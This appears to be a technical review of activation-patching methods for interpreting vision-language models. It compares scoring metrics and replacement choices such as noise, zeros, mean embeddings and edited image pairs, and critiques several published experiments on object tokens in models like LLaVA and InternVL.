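Let $r$ be the correct word for the source image and $r'$ the correct word for the base image, and let the subscripts $s$, $b$ and $p$ stand for the source, base and patched runs. The simplest score is the change in probability, $P_p(r) - P_b(r)$. The logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$$

and the corresponding effect is $\mathrm{LD}_p - \mathrm{LD}_b$. It equals the change in $\log(P(r)/P(r'))$, so other words don't enter into it.

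The two scores can rank sites in opposite orders. In this invented example, the source image shows a blue banana, the base image shows a yellow one, and the vocabulary has three words.

| Run | Logit of "blue" | Logit of "yellow" | Logit of "white" | P(blue) | Logit difference, blue − yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9% | −2 |
| Patch at site A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 26% | −1 |
| Patch at site B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11% | +1 |

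Site A raises the probability of "blue" by 17 percentage points and site B raises it by 2, but site B has the larger effect on the logit difference between "blue" and "yellow", 3 against 1. Much of site A's gain in probability comes from weaker competition from "white". Site B removes the model's preference for "yellow", but "white" then becomes the preferred answer. Probability is the right score for testing whether the model will say "blue", and the logit difference is right for testing whether it favours "blue" over "yellow".

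Zhang and Nanda found a similar discrepancy when GPT-2 XL recalled facts. The patching effects at the last token of a sentence's subject were 4.33 times as large as those at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences in which GPT-2 small has to complete "John gave a book to" with the other name mentioned earlier. Two known heads make the correct name less likely. In the base run, its probability averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average, and measuring probability missed one of the two heads. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and this measure missed both heads, while the logit difference still detected them.

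Another way to score the effect uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The effect is then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_s \| P_b) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_s \| P_p)$. This score covers the whole vocabulary and needs no $r'$, but it also includes changes in wording unrelated to the question.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, based on evidence from text-only models with up to 6 billion parameters. Several studies of images use it. Liu and colleagues compare a correct word with an incorrect one. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) compares an object's original colour with an altered one and patches between two prompts about the same image. The logit difference is harder to use when the base image is noise or has lost its object, because such an image may have no natural answer to use as $r'$.

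*Pathways of Visual Information Flow* contains an instructive case for images. Its score is a normalised restoration, the mediation fraction with probability as the output:

$$R = \frac{P_p(r) - P_b(r)}{P_s(r) - P_b(r)}$$

In one test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to name the position of a shape at the top, bottom, left or right of an image. The researchers gave it a noise image and patched in the question's hidden states, in all layers, from a run on the intact image. Accuracy was 100%, but restoration was only 0.08. Accuracy compared only the four allowed words, and the correct one always ranked highest among them. However, the model's top word overall was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, which left little probability for the correct word. Even on the intact images, "center" was the top word in 184 of 400 cases. When the prompt listed the four allowed words, restoration rose to 0.80.

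A logit difference between, say, "left" and "right" would have detected the surviving information, but it would not have shown that the model's top word was "center". Zhang and Nanda's advice therefore seems sound for images when the question is which of two answers the model favours, but the researcher should also report the top word.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow* also clips restoration to the range from 0 to 1, because a tiny denominator can produce extreme values. Clipping gives every harmful patch a score of 0, as if it had no effect. It also biases averages. For example, scores of −0.3 and +0.3 average 0 before clipping and 0.15 after. Niu and colleagues left their scores unclipped and checked that no pair had a denominator close to zero, which avoids the extreme values while keeping the negative ones.

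The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the patch changes the model's answer to that of the source image. It is easy to understand, but it misses effects too weak to change the top word. In the invented example, neither patch produces "blue", so both sites would score zero. A count of all changed answers would include site B, because "white" replaces "yellow". In its supplementary results, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* reports separately how often the top word matches the source's answer, the base's answer or neither. Answers that match neither can reveal a patch that merely disrupts the model.

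Measuring flip rates precisely also requires many pairs. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* uses 100 per model. In DeepSeek-Janus, patching the image tokens alone appeared to transfer slightly more than patching everything, a difference the paper attributes to one additional flip. With 100 pairs, even zero flips is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

### Scores for longer answers

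Most of these results concern the model's prediction of a single word. Liu and colleagues and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* score the logits at the last position of the prompt. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* does the same, but also includes a test where the researchers supply the beginning of a reply, such as "The dog is located at the", and score the next word. The model relied mainly on the same routes in this test. This extends the finding to a word later in a sentence, though the model doesn't write the sentence itself.

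Scoring only the first token of a longer answer can fail completely. If a model splits numbers into digits, 20 and 25 begin with the same token, and the logit difference between their first tokens is zero in every run. Niu and colleagues therefore use teacher forcing to score the complete number. With $a_{<t}$ for the tokens before $a_t$, the score of an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens, given image $x$ and question $q$, is

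$$S(a) = \log P(a_1 \mid x, q) + \log P(a_2 \mid x, q, a_1) + \dots + \log P(a_T \mid x, q, a_{<T})$$

The margin, $S(a_s) - S(a_b)$, is the score of the source chart's answer minus the score of the base chart's answer. Restoration is then calculated from the margins of the three runs. This extends the logic of the logit difference to answers of several tokens.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues use perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text likely:

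$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log P(a_t \mid x, q, a_{<t})\right)$$

Here $U$ is the set of scored tokens, and $|U|$ is their number. The mediation fraction is $(\mathrm{PPL}_b - \mathrm{PPL}_p)/(\mathrm{PPL}_b - \mathrm{PPL}_s)$. For bounding boxes, $U$ excludes template tokens such as brackets, because the model predicts them with near certainty whatever the image shows.

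Suppose a box has four informative tokens and eight template tokens, and the template tokens have probability 1 in every run. Each informative token has probability 0.1 in the base run, 0.5 in the source run and 0.2 in the patched run. Without the template tokens, the perplexities are 10, 2 and 5, and the mediation fraction is 0.63. With them, the perplexities are 2.15, 1.26 and 1.71, and the fraction falls to 0.50. Using log-probabilities instead of perplexity would give 0.43. Fractions from studies that score answers differently are therefore hard to compare.

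Teacher forcing also has limitations. The model predicts each coordinate of the box from the correct earlier coordinates, even if it would have written different ones. A coordinate that is off by 0.01 counts as a different token, although the resulting box would be almost as good.

Lists are even harder to score. Schaumlöffel and colleagues normally tested classification by asking the model to list all the objects in the image. Five objects can be listed in 120 orders, so the model may give any one order a low probability even if it would reliably name all five. A patch that changes only the order will also change the perplexity of a fixed list. The team found these scores too noisy for mediation analysis. For patching, they instead asked "Is there a {class} in the image?", with the object's name filled in, so that a single token decides the answer.

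The models reported absent objects more often when asked a yes/no question than when asked to list the objects in the image. After the researchers removed the object from the image, the three models still answered "yes" in 56 to 70% of cases but named the object in only 27 to 45% of their lists. Schaumlöffel and colleagues argue that this does no harm because only the image differs between the two runs. A general tendency to say "yes" therefore can't explain a difference between the runs. But if a model says "yes" to both images, the total effect may be small, and dividing by a small effect makes the mediation fraction unstable. The result also applies to judging whether a named object is present, which is easier than producing the name.

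When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed tokens, blocked attention or switched off heads, they scored the content of the text that the model wrote freely. They counted a list as correct if the object's name appeared anywhere in it. For a box, they computed the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. They then averaged the shares of boxes that scored above 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These measures tolerate differences in order and small errors in position, but like the flip rate, they miss changes that don't cross a threshold. For patching, they used perplexity instead.

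### Image regions behind chosen words

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, score chosen words within a whole caption. Their method, EAGLE, removes regions of the image and leaves the activations alone, so it measures effects of the input without identifying a mediator. It divides the image into a set $V$ of small regions. For a selection $S$ of these regions and chosen words $v_1, \dots, v_n$ at positions $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it computes an insight score for sufficiency and a necessity score:

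$$s_{\text{insight}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(v_i \mid S, q, y_{<t_i})$$

$$s_{\text{necessity}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[1 - P(v_i \mid V \setminus S, q, y_{<t_i})\right]$$

The first is high when the selected regions alone make the words likely, and the second is high when removing those regions makes the words unlikely. Both keep the preceding text $y_{<t_i}$ fixed, so in a caption that mentions a "banana tree", the word "banana" may make "tree" likely whatever the image shows.

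EAGLE starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the sum of the two scores. Ranking 64 regions this way takes 2,080 evaluations. EAGLE took about 258 seconds per caption with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 804 seconds with InternVL3.5-4B, whereas the gradient-based LLaVA-CAM took 15 and 54 seconds.

Chen and colleagues evaluate the ranking by adding regions in order (insertion) and removing them in order (deletion), averaging the words' probability in each case. Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for deletion. On captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a search using only the insight score reached 0.698 for insertion and 0.525 for deletion, while a search using only the necessity score reached 0.618 and 0.461. The regions that suffice for a caption therefore differ somewhat from those it depends on most. Using both scores gave 0.701 and 0.460.

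EAGLE beat the other methods on these measures by an average of 20.0% for insertion and 13.4% for deletion on captions. Part of that lead arises because its search maximises nearly the same quantities that the evaluation measures. A more independent test checks whether the highest-ranked point lies inside the box around the object that a word names. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, EAGLE's point did in 81% of cases, against 66% for the best competing method.

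Chen and colleagues also propose an influence score that measures how much a word depends on the image, but they define it inconsistently. As image regions appear step by step, the main text adds up how much the word's probability exceeds its minimum at each step, while the algorithm in the supplement adds up how much it falls below its maximum. Suppose the probability is 0.1 after the first of ten steps and 0.9 after each of the other nine. The first definition gives 7.2 and the second gives 0.8. If the probability instead stays at 0.1 until it rises to 0.9 at the last step, the two scores swap, so the definitions can rank the same two words in opposite order.

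## What should a visual representation be replaced with?

The replacement determines what a patching effect measures. Replacing a photograph with noise removes everything the model could use in it, while a matched photograph may change only one property.

The table lists the common replacements. The text prompt stays the same in every case.

| Replacement | What stays the same | What else changes | Has the language model met such inputs? | Question it answers |
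|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the visual tokens | Number and order of tokens | Length and direction of every vector | No | How much does the answer depend on usable visual information? |
| Zeros | Number and order of tokens | How other positions divide their attention | No | What happens if these tokens supply no content? |
| Blank image | The format of a real image | The image now shows an empty surface | Probably seldom | How does the answer differ from one about an empty picture? |
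| Mean visual embedding | What images have in common | All variation between images | No single image produces it | What does this image add to an average one? |
| Another image's activations | Each vector comes from a real image | Everything that differs between the images | Yes for a complete set, no for a mixture | Which activations make the model answer as if it saw the other image? |
| Edited image | Ideally, everything outside the edit | Texture and edges around the edit | Nearly, if the edit is good | Which activations carry the edited property? |
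| Inpainted image without the object | The rest of the scene | The background that fills the gap | Nearly, if the filling is good | What does the object add to its context? |
| Mirrored image | Objects, colours and sizes | The position of almost everything, and any writing | Mostly | Which activations carry left and right? |

### Noise, zeros and averages

Adding independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a vector of $d$ numbers raises its expected squared length by $d\sigma^2$. With strong noise, the language model therefore receives vectors far longer than any the connector produces. A noise image can also make a model use a different route for visual information.

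Zeros look more neutral, but they disturb attention. In Vicuna, the language model of LLaVA-1.5, a zero vector has a zero key and a zero value. The zero value contributes nothing to the position that attends to it. The zero key, however, gives an attention score of 0, which the softmax turns into a positive weight. Suppose the answer position gives one text token a score of 5 and each of the 576 visual tokens a score of −3. The text token's weight before and after zeroing the visual tokens is

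$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+576\,e^{-3}} \approx 0.84, \qquad \frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+576} \approx 0.20$$

In this invented case, zeroing cuts the text token's contribution to about a quarter, although the text is unchanged. Attention knockout avoids this by setting the scores to minus infinity, but it raises the text token's weight to 1. Zeros at the input also don't stay zero, because the visual positions take in whatever text precedes the image from the first layer on.

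A blank image passes through the encoder and connector, so the language model receives vectors in the usual format. But a grey rectangle still has visual content, which may bias the model towards "grey" when the question is about the colour of a bus. The total effect then includes that bias.

Leaving the image out isn't neutral either. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 4,500 visual questions. It answered 88.3% correctly with the image, 72.3% with a written description in its place, and 84.4% with a new picture generated from that description. The image generator may have added plausible details, but it had no other information about the original photograph, so part of the loss seems to come from the lack of input in image form. The model's confidence also became less reliable. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between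 confidence and accuracy, was 0.09 with the original image, 0.25 with the description and 0.15 with the new picture. A patching score based on probabilities will reflect these shifts in confidence as well as the missing content.

Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA correctly answered 39.8% of multiple-choice questions that involve no image, compared with 53.9% for Vicuna, the language model it was built from. They attribute the gap to the missing visual input. But adding a generated picture raised LLaVA's accuracy only to 40.1%, so the changes that visual training made to Vicuna's weights probably explain more of the gap. Either way, researchers cannot treat LLaVA without an image as equivalent to Vicuna.

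A mean embedding keeps the typical size and direction of visual tokens better than zeros do. A single mean over all positions puts the same vector in all 576 places, which resembles an image of one repeated patch. A separate mean for each position preserves regularities, such as sky near the top of outdoor photographs, but still discards the relations between neighbouring patches. A mean can also lie where no real embedding does. If the embeddings of red buses lie at one end of a direction and those of blue buses at the other, their mean lies in the middle, where there may be no bus embeddings.

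### From noise to matched photographs

Palit and colleagues used noise in their causal tracing of BLIP. They selected 200 questions about colour, a category in which BLIP was 80% accurate. For each image, they drew a random factor $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5, and multiplied all 577 patch embeddings by it. They then restored the state of one token in one layer at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

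Only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers had a clear effect, while in the answer decoder the last three layers mattered most. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the image and the question separately until the end, or that its final layers may override what earlier layers contributed.

Another possible explanation for BLIP's failure is that the noise gave the embeddings the wrong scale or sign, although they still contained the colour. If $\varepsilon$ is a single number, as their description indicates, multiplying by it removes no information unless it is zero, because dividing by $\varepsilon$ recovers every embedding. But the multiplication does change the attention weights. For example, two patches with attention scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27%. Multiplying by 5 changes the scores to 10 and 5, which gives the first patch 99% of the weight. Multiplying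 by −5 gives the second patch 99% instead, and about 42% of draws from this distribution are negative.

Each later layer of the question encoder takes in the corrupted image again. A token restored in layer 5 is therefore exposed to the wrong-sized embeddings in layer 6 and every later layer, while a token restored in the last layer is not. This could produce a late peak even if the middle layers are important for processing ordinary images.

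Nothing about photographs determines how strong the noise should be, either. Palit and colleagues tried standard deviations from 0.1 to 30. The average restoration generally fell as the noise grew, and some values were negative. They chose 5 to avoid noise so weak that restoration was trivial or so strong that it was impossible.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (*What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, 2024) replaced the noise with a second photograph that differs in one labelled concept, such as a goat instead of a puppy lying on grass. Their method, NOTICE, takes such pairs from three datasets: SVO-Probes, which varies the subject, verb or object of a scene; MIT-States, which varies the state of an object (a modern or an ancient building); and a dataset of faces with different expressions. BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B chose between two answers to questions such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" For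 each dataset, the team selected 500 questions that BLIP answered correctly and put the correct option first in half of them.

In BLIP, the image pairs revealed effects in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers, whereas noise revealed effects only in the last layer, so the noise at least partly caused the late peak. Later layers also take in the wrong photograph again when the base image is a goat, so this repeated input cannot by itself explain the peak. The abnormal scale of the noised embeddings probably contributed.

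Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that the pairs are more reliable because the middle layers also matter in text-only models. That is weak support, since a flawed method can still produce an expected result. A better argument is that two kinds of pairs gave very similar patterns across layers: pairs of separate photographs, and pairs in which the image generator Stable Diffusion made the second image by repainting part of the first.

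They also patched single attention heads. In BLIP, three cross-attention heads had consistently large effects, at least two standard deviations above the average. Judging from attention maps, one of them seems to link words to the matching image regions, and another seems to turn attention away from the object. In LLaVA, patching heads at the correct answer's word changed the logit difference by at most 0.016, while patching at the final "Assistant:" label changed it by up to 0.4. The important heads in LLaVA seemed only to reduce attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive a lot of it. The patching shows that these heads affect the answers, but their functions are less certain because they were inferred from attention maps.

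Matched photographs also differ in more than the labelled concept. A photograph of a puppy on one lawn and a photograph of a goat on another differ in background, lighting and camera angle, and patching copies all of this. The pairs also represent only what the models can do well. BLIP answered 16% of the SVO-Probes questions correctly, and LLaVA 41%, under a rule that required an exact match in wording.

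### Editing one property

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) edited one property within a single photograph. They started with 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA, a dataset of photographs with detailed annotations. The questions concerned attributes (colour or material), objects, and relations such as "holding" or "to the left of". GPT-4o rewrote each question with one property changed, a segmentation model outlined the relevant region, and an image editor repainted it. They discarded about 10% of the edits because they had failed or altered something outside the region. They kept only cases in which the vision-language model answered correctly on the original image and differently on the edited one.

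In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, patching suggested that the language model connects the question with objects in earlier layers (about 5 to 10) than with attributes and relations (about 9 to 15). Noise would make this distinction hard to draw because it removes a shirt together with its colour. A patch that restores the answer to "Is the shirt blue?" may then have restored the colour, the shirt or both. An edit that only recolours the shirt keeps the shirt in both runs, so they differ only in its colour.

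To compare replacements, Wang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for the original and the altered image. A similarity of 1 means the features point in the same direction. For colour questions, their edits averaged 0.92, compared with 0.69 for redrawing the whole image with a diffusion model and 0.60 for masking. Gaussian noise ranged from 0.88 at its weakest to 0.34 at its strongest. The edits therefore left most of the image's features intact, but this measure can't establish that they worked, because an edit that changed nothing would score 1.

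Some edits may not have changed what the image shows. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten worked examples, and in five of them the rewritten question describes the scene as it already is. In one, the shirt is black, the original question is "Is the shirt blue?", and the rewritten question asks whether it is black, so the edit would repaint a black shirt black. Requiring the model's answer to change should remove most such cases, but it would keep those in which a flaw in the repainting changed the answer.

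For attention heads, Wang and colleagues used a different replacement. They replaced one head's output with the mean output of the other heads in its layer and measured the change in the correct answer's probability. Helpful heads were mostly specific to attributes, objects or relations, while harmful ones tended to be the same for all three. The mean of other heads is an odd substitute, since each head writes to the hidden state through its own part of the output matrix. But a control makes the result more credible. Removing ten random heads lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 84.7 to 84.6%, whereas removing the ten most helpful lowered it to 82.3% and removing the ten most harmful raised it to 88.5%.

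Those figures come from testing the heads on the same questions used to choose them, which favours the chosen heads. When Wang and colleagues chose heads using a random 10% of the questions and amplified or weakened those heads, LLaVA's accuracy on the full set still rose from 83.6% to 86.3%.

### When the replacement breaks the model

An activation is off-distribution if the model hardly ever produces it on ordinary inputs. Such an activation may disrupt later layers and trigger computations that no real image would. The resulting effect is real, but it is weak evidence of how the model normally uses the image.

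In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common interventions on language models. One adds the mean difference between two classes, another rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder, and the third searches for directions that encode a chosen variable. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

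Copying values from real runs can still produce combinations of activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. The same can happen when a researcher inserts the visual tokens of a goat among those of a kitchen photograph, because no single real image produced that combination of tokens.

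Leaving the natural range can be harmless. If $Wv = 0$ for the next weight matrix $W$, adding $v$ to an activation changes nothing that $W$ passes on. To show how it can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small circuit of three units whose outputs add up to a score $s$:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75\,h_1 + 0.25\,h_2 + 0.5\,h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

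$$s = u_1 + u_2 + u_3$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_4$ are the four numbers in the input $h$, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The circuit assigns an input to class A if $s$ is positive. Each class has two natural inputs, and the intervention adds the difference between the class means, $\delta = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the inputs of class B.

| Input | $h$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
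| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

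The intervention moves both B inputs into class A. For the first, it does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural inputs. A researcher who looked only at $s$ would wrongly conclude that the intervention had reproduced the circuit's normal way of recognising A.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting altered activations back onto the region between the natural examples of the intended class. Here, both altered inputs land on the mean of A. This removes the false effect, but it also removes the effect in the second case, which used only unit 1, a unit that natural A inputs also activate. The mean of two A inputs isn't recognised as A, which is another reason to distrust mean embeddings as typical values.

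An intervention's distance from natural activations does not reliably show whether its result can be trusted. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. No benchmark prompt activated these pathways, so Liu and Chen could determine which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures identified the successes that depended on hidden pathways with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These interventions thus tended to lie closer to natural activations than the sound ones. High similarity between original and edited features, like that in *V-SEAM*, therefore cannot establish that a patch worked by the model's usual mechanism.

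Liu and Chen propose rerunning the patched model while holding each later neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the patch's effect shrinks, it depended on unusual activity. This test identified misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of their range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

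In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons, but only when the search method could not use the directions that normally carry the answer. Ordinary patching may therefore have this problem less often than the constructed examples suggest. But the evidence comes from text-only models, and the test is weak at detecting unusual combinations of neurons, which a mixture of two images could create.

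### Remedies and their limits

Matched pairs are the best general source of replacements, because every copied vector comes from a real or realistic image. They work only for properties that someone can photograph or edit separately, and copying part of an image can still create an unnatural mixture. When no suitable pair exists, per-position means are preferable to zeros or a single overall mean. Repeating the experiment with a second replacement, as Golovanevsky and colleagues did, also helps, because an effect that appears under both is less likely to be an artefact of either.

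A random-token control tests whether an effect is due only to the number of tokens disturbed. If an object covers 40 visual tokens, the researcher also ablates 40 randomly chosen ones and compares the damage. The comparison is imperfect because the object's tokens form a compact group, while random ones are scattered. Ablating a random sample may also do unusual damage if it includes a patch that receives very high attention.

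With edited pairs, patching tokens far from the edit is too weak a control, because those tokens are almost the same in both images and copying them changes little however the model uses them. A stricter control changes the same object in a way that is irrelevant to the question. For example, to test whether the tokens over a bus carry its colour, the researcher could also patch them from an image in which only the advertisement on its side has changed.

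### Edits that change too much or too little

Even careful image edits have side effects. When Golovanevsky and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a different scene, it sometimes added extra fingers to a hand, and it followed prompts with simple words such as "grass" better than prompts with "meadow". Removing a cup may leave its shadow on the table, and recolouring a bus may alter its reflections. If such a side effect influences the model's answer, researchers will wrongly attribute that influence to the edited property.

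Mirroring an image avoids generated content but moves almost everything in it. In a 24 by 24 grid, the third column of the mirrored image shows what was in column 22. Patching a token at the same position therefore changes what it shows as well as which side of the original image it comes from. Writing in the image becomes unreadable, and an object in the exact centre doesn't move. Mirroring suits questions such as "Is the cup to the left of the plate?", provided the researcher tracks which tokens cover each object after mirroring.

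Removing an object raises a different problem, because the remaining scene may still suggest it. A desk with a keyboard and a monitor suggests a computer mouse even after the mouse is painted out. Suppose the logit difference between "yes" and "no" is +3 with the mouse and +2 without it. The total effect is only 1, although the model confidently answers "yes" in both runs. This influence of context helps explain why the models that Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested so often reported objects that were no longer in the image. Replacing the mouse with a different object, such as a stapler, leaves the context in place but gives the model visible evidence for another answer.

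Blurring the region of an image that a question is about often barely changes the model's answer. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred this region and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions before and after. Across six models and three benchmarks, the divergence was below 0.05 for 40 to 97% of items, depending on the model and benchmark. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 items, the divergence was below 0.05 for 41.5% of items when the region was blurred and for 6% when the whole image was blurred. For the same question, the total effect can therefore be large when the whole image is blurred and almost zero when only the region that seems most relevant is blurred.

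Zhang attributes this to a language model that ignores what its encoder detects. On 83 items with small effects, linear classifiers using each model's own encoder could tell blurred from clean images in 72 to 79% of cases, but the top word changed in only 2 to 11%. This doesn't establish that the models ignored relevant evidence, because a classifier can detect blur even when the image still contains the information the question requires, such as the color of a bus. Zhang also subtracts the rate of changed answers from the classifier's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71, but a classifier that guessed would produce a gap of 0.5 if no answers changed. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurs images step by step on twelve benchmarks and is more cautious, allowing that an unchanged answer may be justified when enough evidence survives.

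The researcher has to exclude items with almost no total effect before calculating mediation fractions, and report how many there were. The results then apply only to questions on which the edit matters. Requiring a changed answer, as Wang and colleagues do, discards every case in which the model became less certain but kept its answer. A threshold on the divergence can also discard such cases. If there are only two possible words and the probability of the correct one falls from 90 to 78%, the divergence is just under 0.05, so a threshold of 0.05 would exclude the item even though the logit difference falls from 2.20 to 1.27. A researcher who measures effects by logit difference should therefore set the threshold on the logit difference too.

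## Which visual tokens carry what the text reports?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested directly which visual tokens matter by replacing one group at a time and observing what the model could no longer report. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 either to list the objects in a photograph or to give the bounding box of a named object.

### Replacing an object's tokens

They took photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and kept objects that were the only one of their kind in the image and filled between 0.4% and 60% of it. To exclude objects that a model can guess from the scene, they painted each object out and kept only those that all three models recognised in the original image but not in the edited one. This left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images.

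The filter may not have ruled out all guessing from the scene, because it probably used a different question from the experiment's list prompt. If it had used the same prompt, the intact models would have named every object, but they named only 58 to 83%.

The team replaced each selected token, after the connector, with the average visual embedding of a separate set of photographs. An object's tokens included every token that overlapped its outline by at least one pixel, in both the tiles and the thumbnail for InternVL. For comparison, the team also replaced random tokens, tokens with unusually long vectors (more than two standard deviations above the mean), and the tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient of the correct answer's score along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. The table gives the scores in percent.

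| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B, box | LLaVA-7B, name | InternVL, box | InternVL, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object without its outer ring | 31.7 | 55.3 | 72.4 | 81.9 |
| Object | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Object plus one surrounding ring | 0.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| Highest gradients | 15.8 | 44.0 | 16.2 | 71.0 |
| Random | 35.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 83.0 |
| Longest vectors | 35.1 | 59.5 | 72.6 | 83.4 |

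In LLaVA-7B, the object's tokens make up about 8% of the total, and the gradient and random rows use the same share. Replacing the object's tokens removes most of the model's ability to name or locate the object, while replacing the same number of random tokens has almost no effect. In InternVL, the object's tokens make up 10 to 13% of the total, and the comparison rows use 16%.

The evidence that the object's tokens carry the information is weaker for InternVL's boxes, where replacing the high-gradient tokens did nearly as much damage. When the team replaced equal numbers of each on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, the results were almost the same, at 26.4% for object tokens and 27.0% for high-gradient tokens. Many of the high-gradient tokens may lie on the object, so this doesn't show that the information lies outside it. For naming, the results differed clearly, at 52.9% for object tokens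 and 89.3% for high-gradient tokens.

Replacing only an object's interior tokens had little effect, so the outer ring usually suffices for both tasks. Part of this result is an artefact of size, though, because the smallest objects in the set cover the area of two or three LLaVA patches and have no interior to replace.

InternVL receives every object twice, once in the tiles and once in the thumbnail, and replacing one copy is much less harmful than replacing both. The box score fell by 9.7 points when the object was replaced only in the tiles, by 36.4 when it was replaced only in the thumbnail, and by 61.4 when it was replaced in both. The corresponding losses for naming were 6.6, 9.5 and 50.1 points. Redundancy produces this pattern, a joint loss far larger than the sum of the separate losses, as in the banana example, though Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe it as synergy rather than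 redundancy. For small objects, however, the box score fell by 64.8 points without the thumbnail's copy and by 54.3 without the tiles' copy. These losses add up to more than 100, so the model needs both copies for small objects.

### An object's extent and its inner arrangement

To learn how the tokens determine a box, Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied randomly chosen tokens from the object into the one or two rings of tokens around it. A token from a dog's eye might then appear below its mouth or in the grass beside it. With one added ring, the predicted boxes best matched the true box enlarged by one token on each side. With two rings, they best matched the true box enlarged by two. The language model therefore seems to draw the box around the positions that hold the object's vectors, even when those vectors are in the wrong order. The team calls this containerization.

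Shuffling the tokens within an object tests whether their order affects the box. It made little difference in LLaVA, where the box score stayed at 35.3% in the 7-billion-parameter version and fell from 47.0% to 45.2% in the 13-billion one. But in InternVL the score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, so the arrangement inside the object accounts for almost half of it. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that performance drops only slightly.

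InternVL's coarser grid may explain some of this. Its thumbnail has 16 tokens per side, compared with LLaVA's 24, so moving a token that contains part of an edge displaces that edge further. InternVL's boxes are also more accurate to begin with, so they can lose more accuracy. The claim that object tokens mark only an object's extent fits LLaVA well but InternVL only roughly.

Shuffling all the visual tokens reduced the box scores to between 0.3% and 4.7% but did not prevent object naming. LLaVA-7B named 62.4% of the objects when the tokens were fully shuffled, compared with 58.1% when they were in their original order.

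### A word in place of an object

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the ablation to video in *CIRCUITPROBE*, with a design inspired by Neo and colleagues' work on single images. They tested image-trained and video-trained versions of LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision on questions about actions and their order. They again replaced tokens with a mean embedding, but only those whose patches lay completely inside the object's bounding box.

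In the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, replacing an average of 354 object tokens reduced accuracy on open questions from 100% to 17.3%, while replacing 900 random tokens reduced it to 89.3%. The drop for the object tokens alone is therefore 82.7 points. The paper's text gives 92.6 points for object tokens, but that figure is for a larger selection with two extra rings of tokens.

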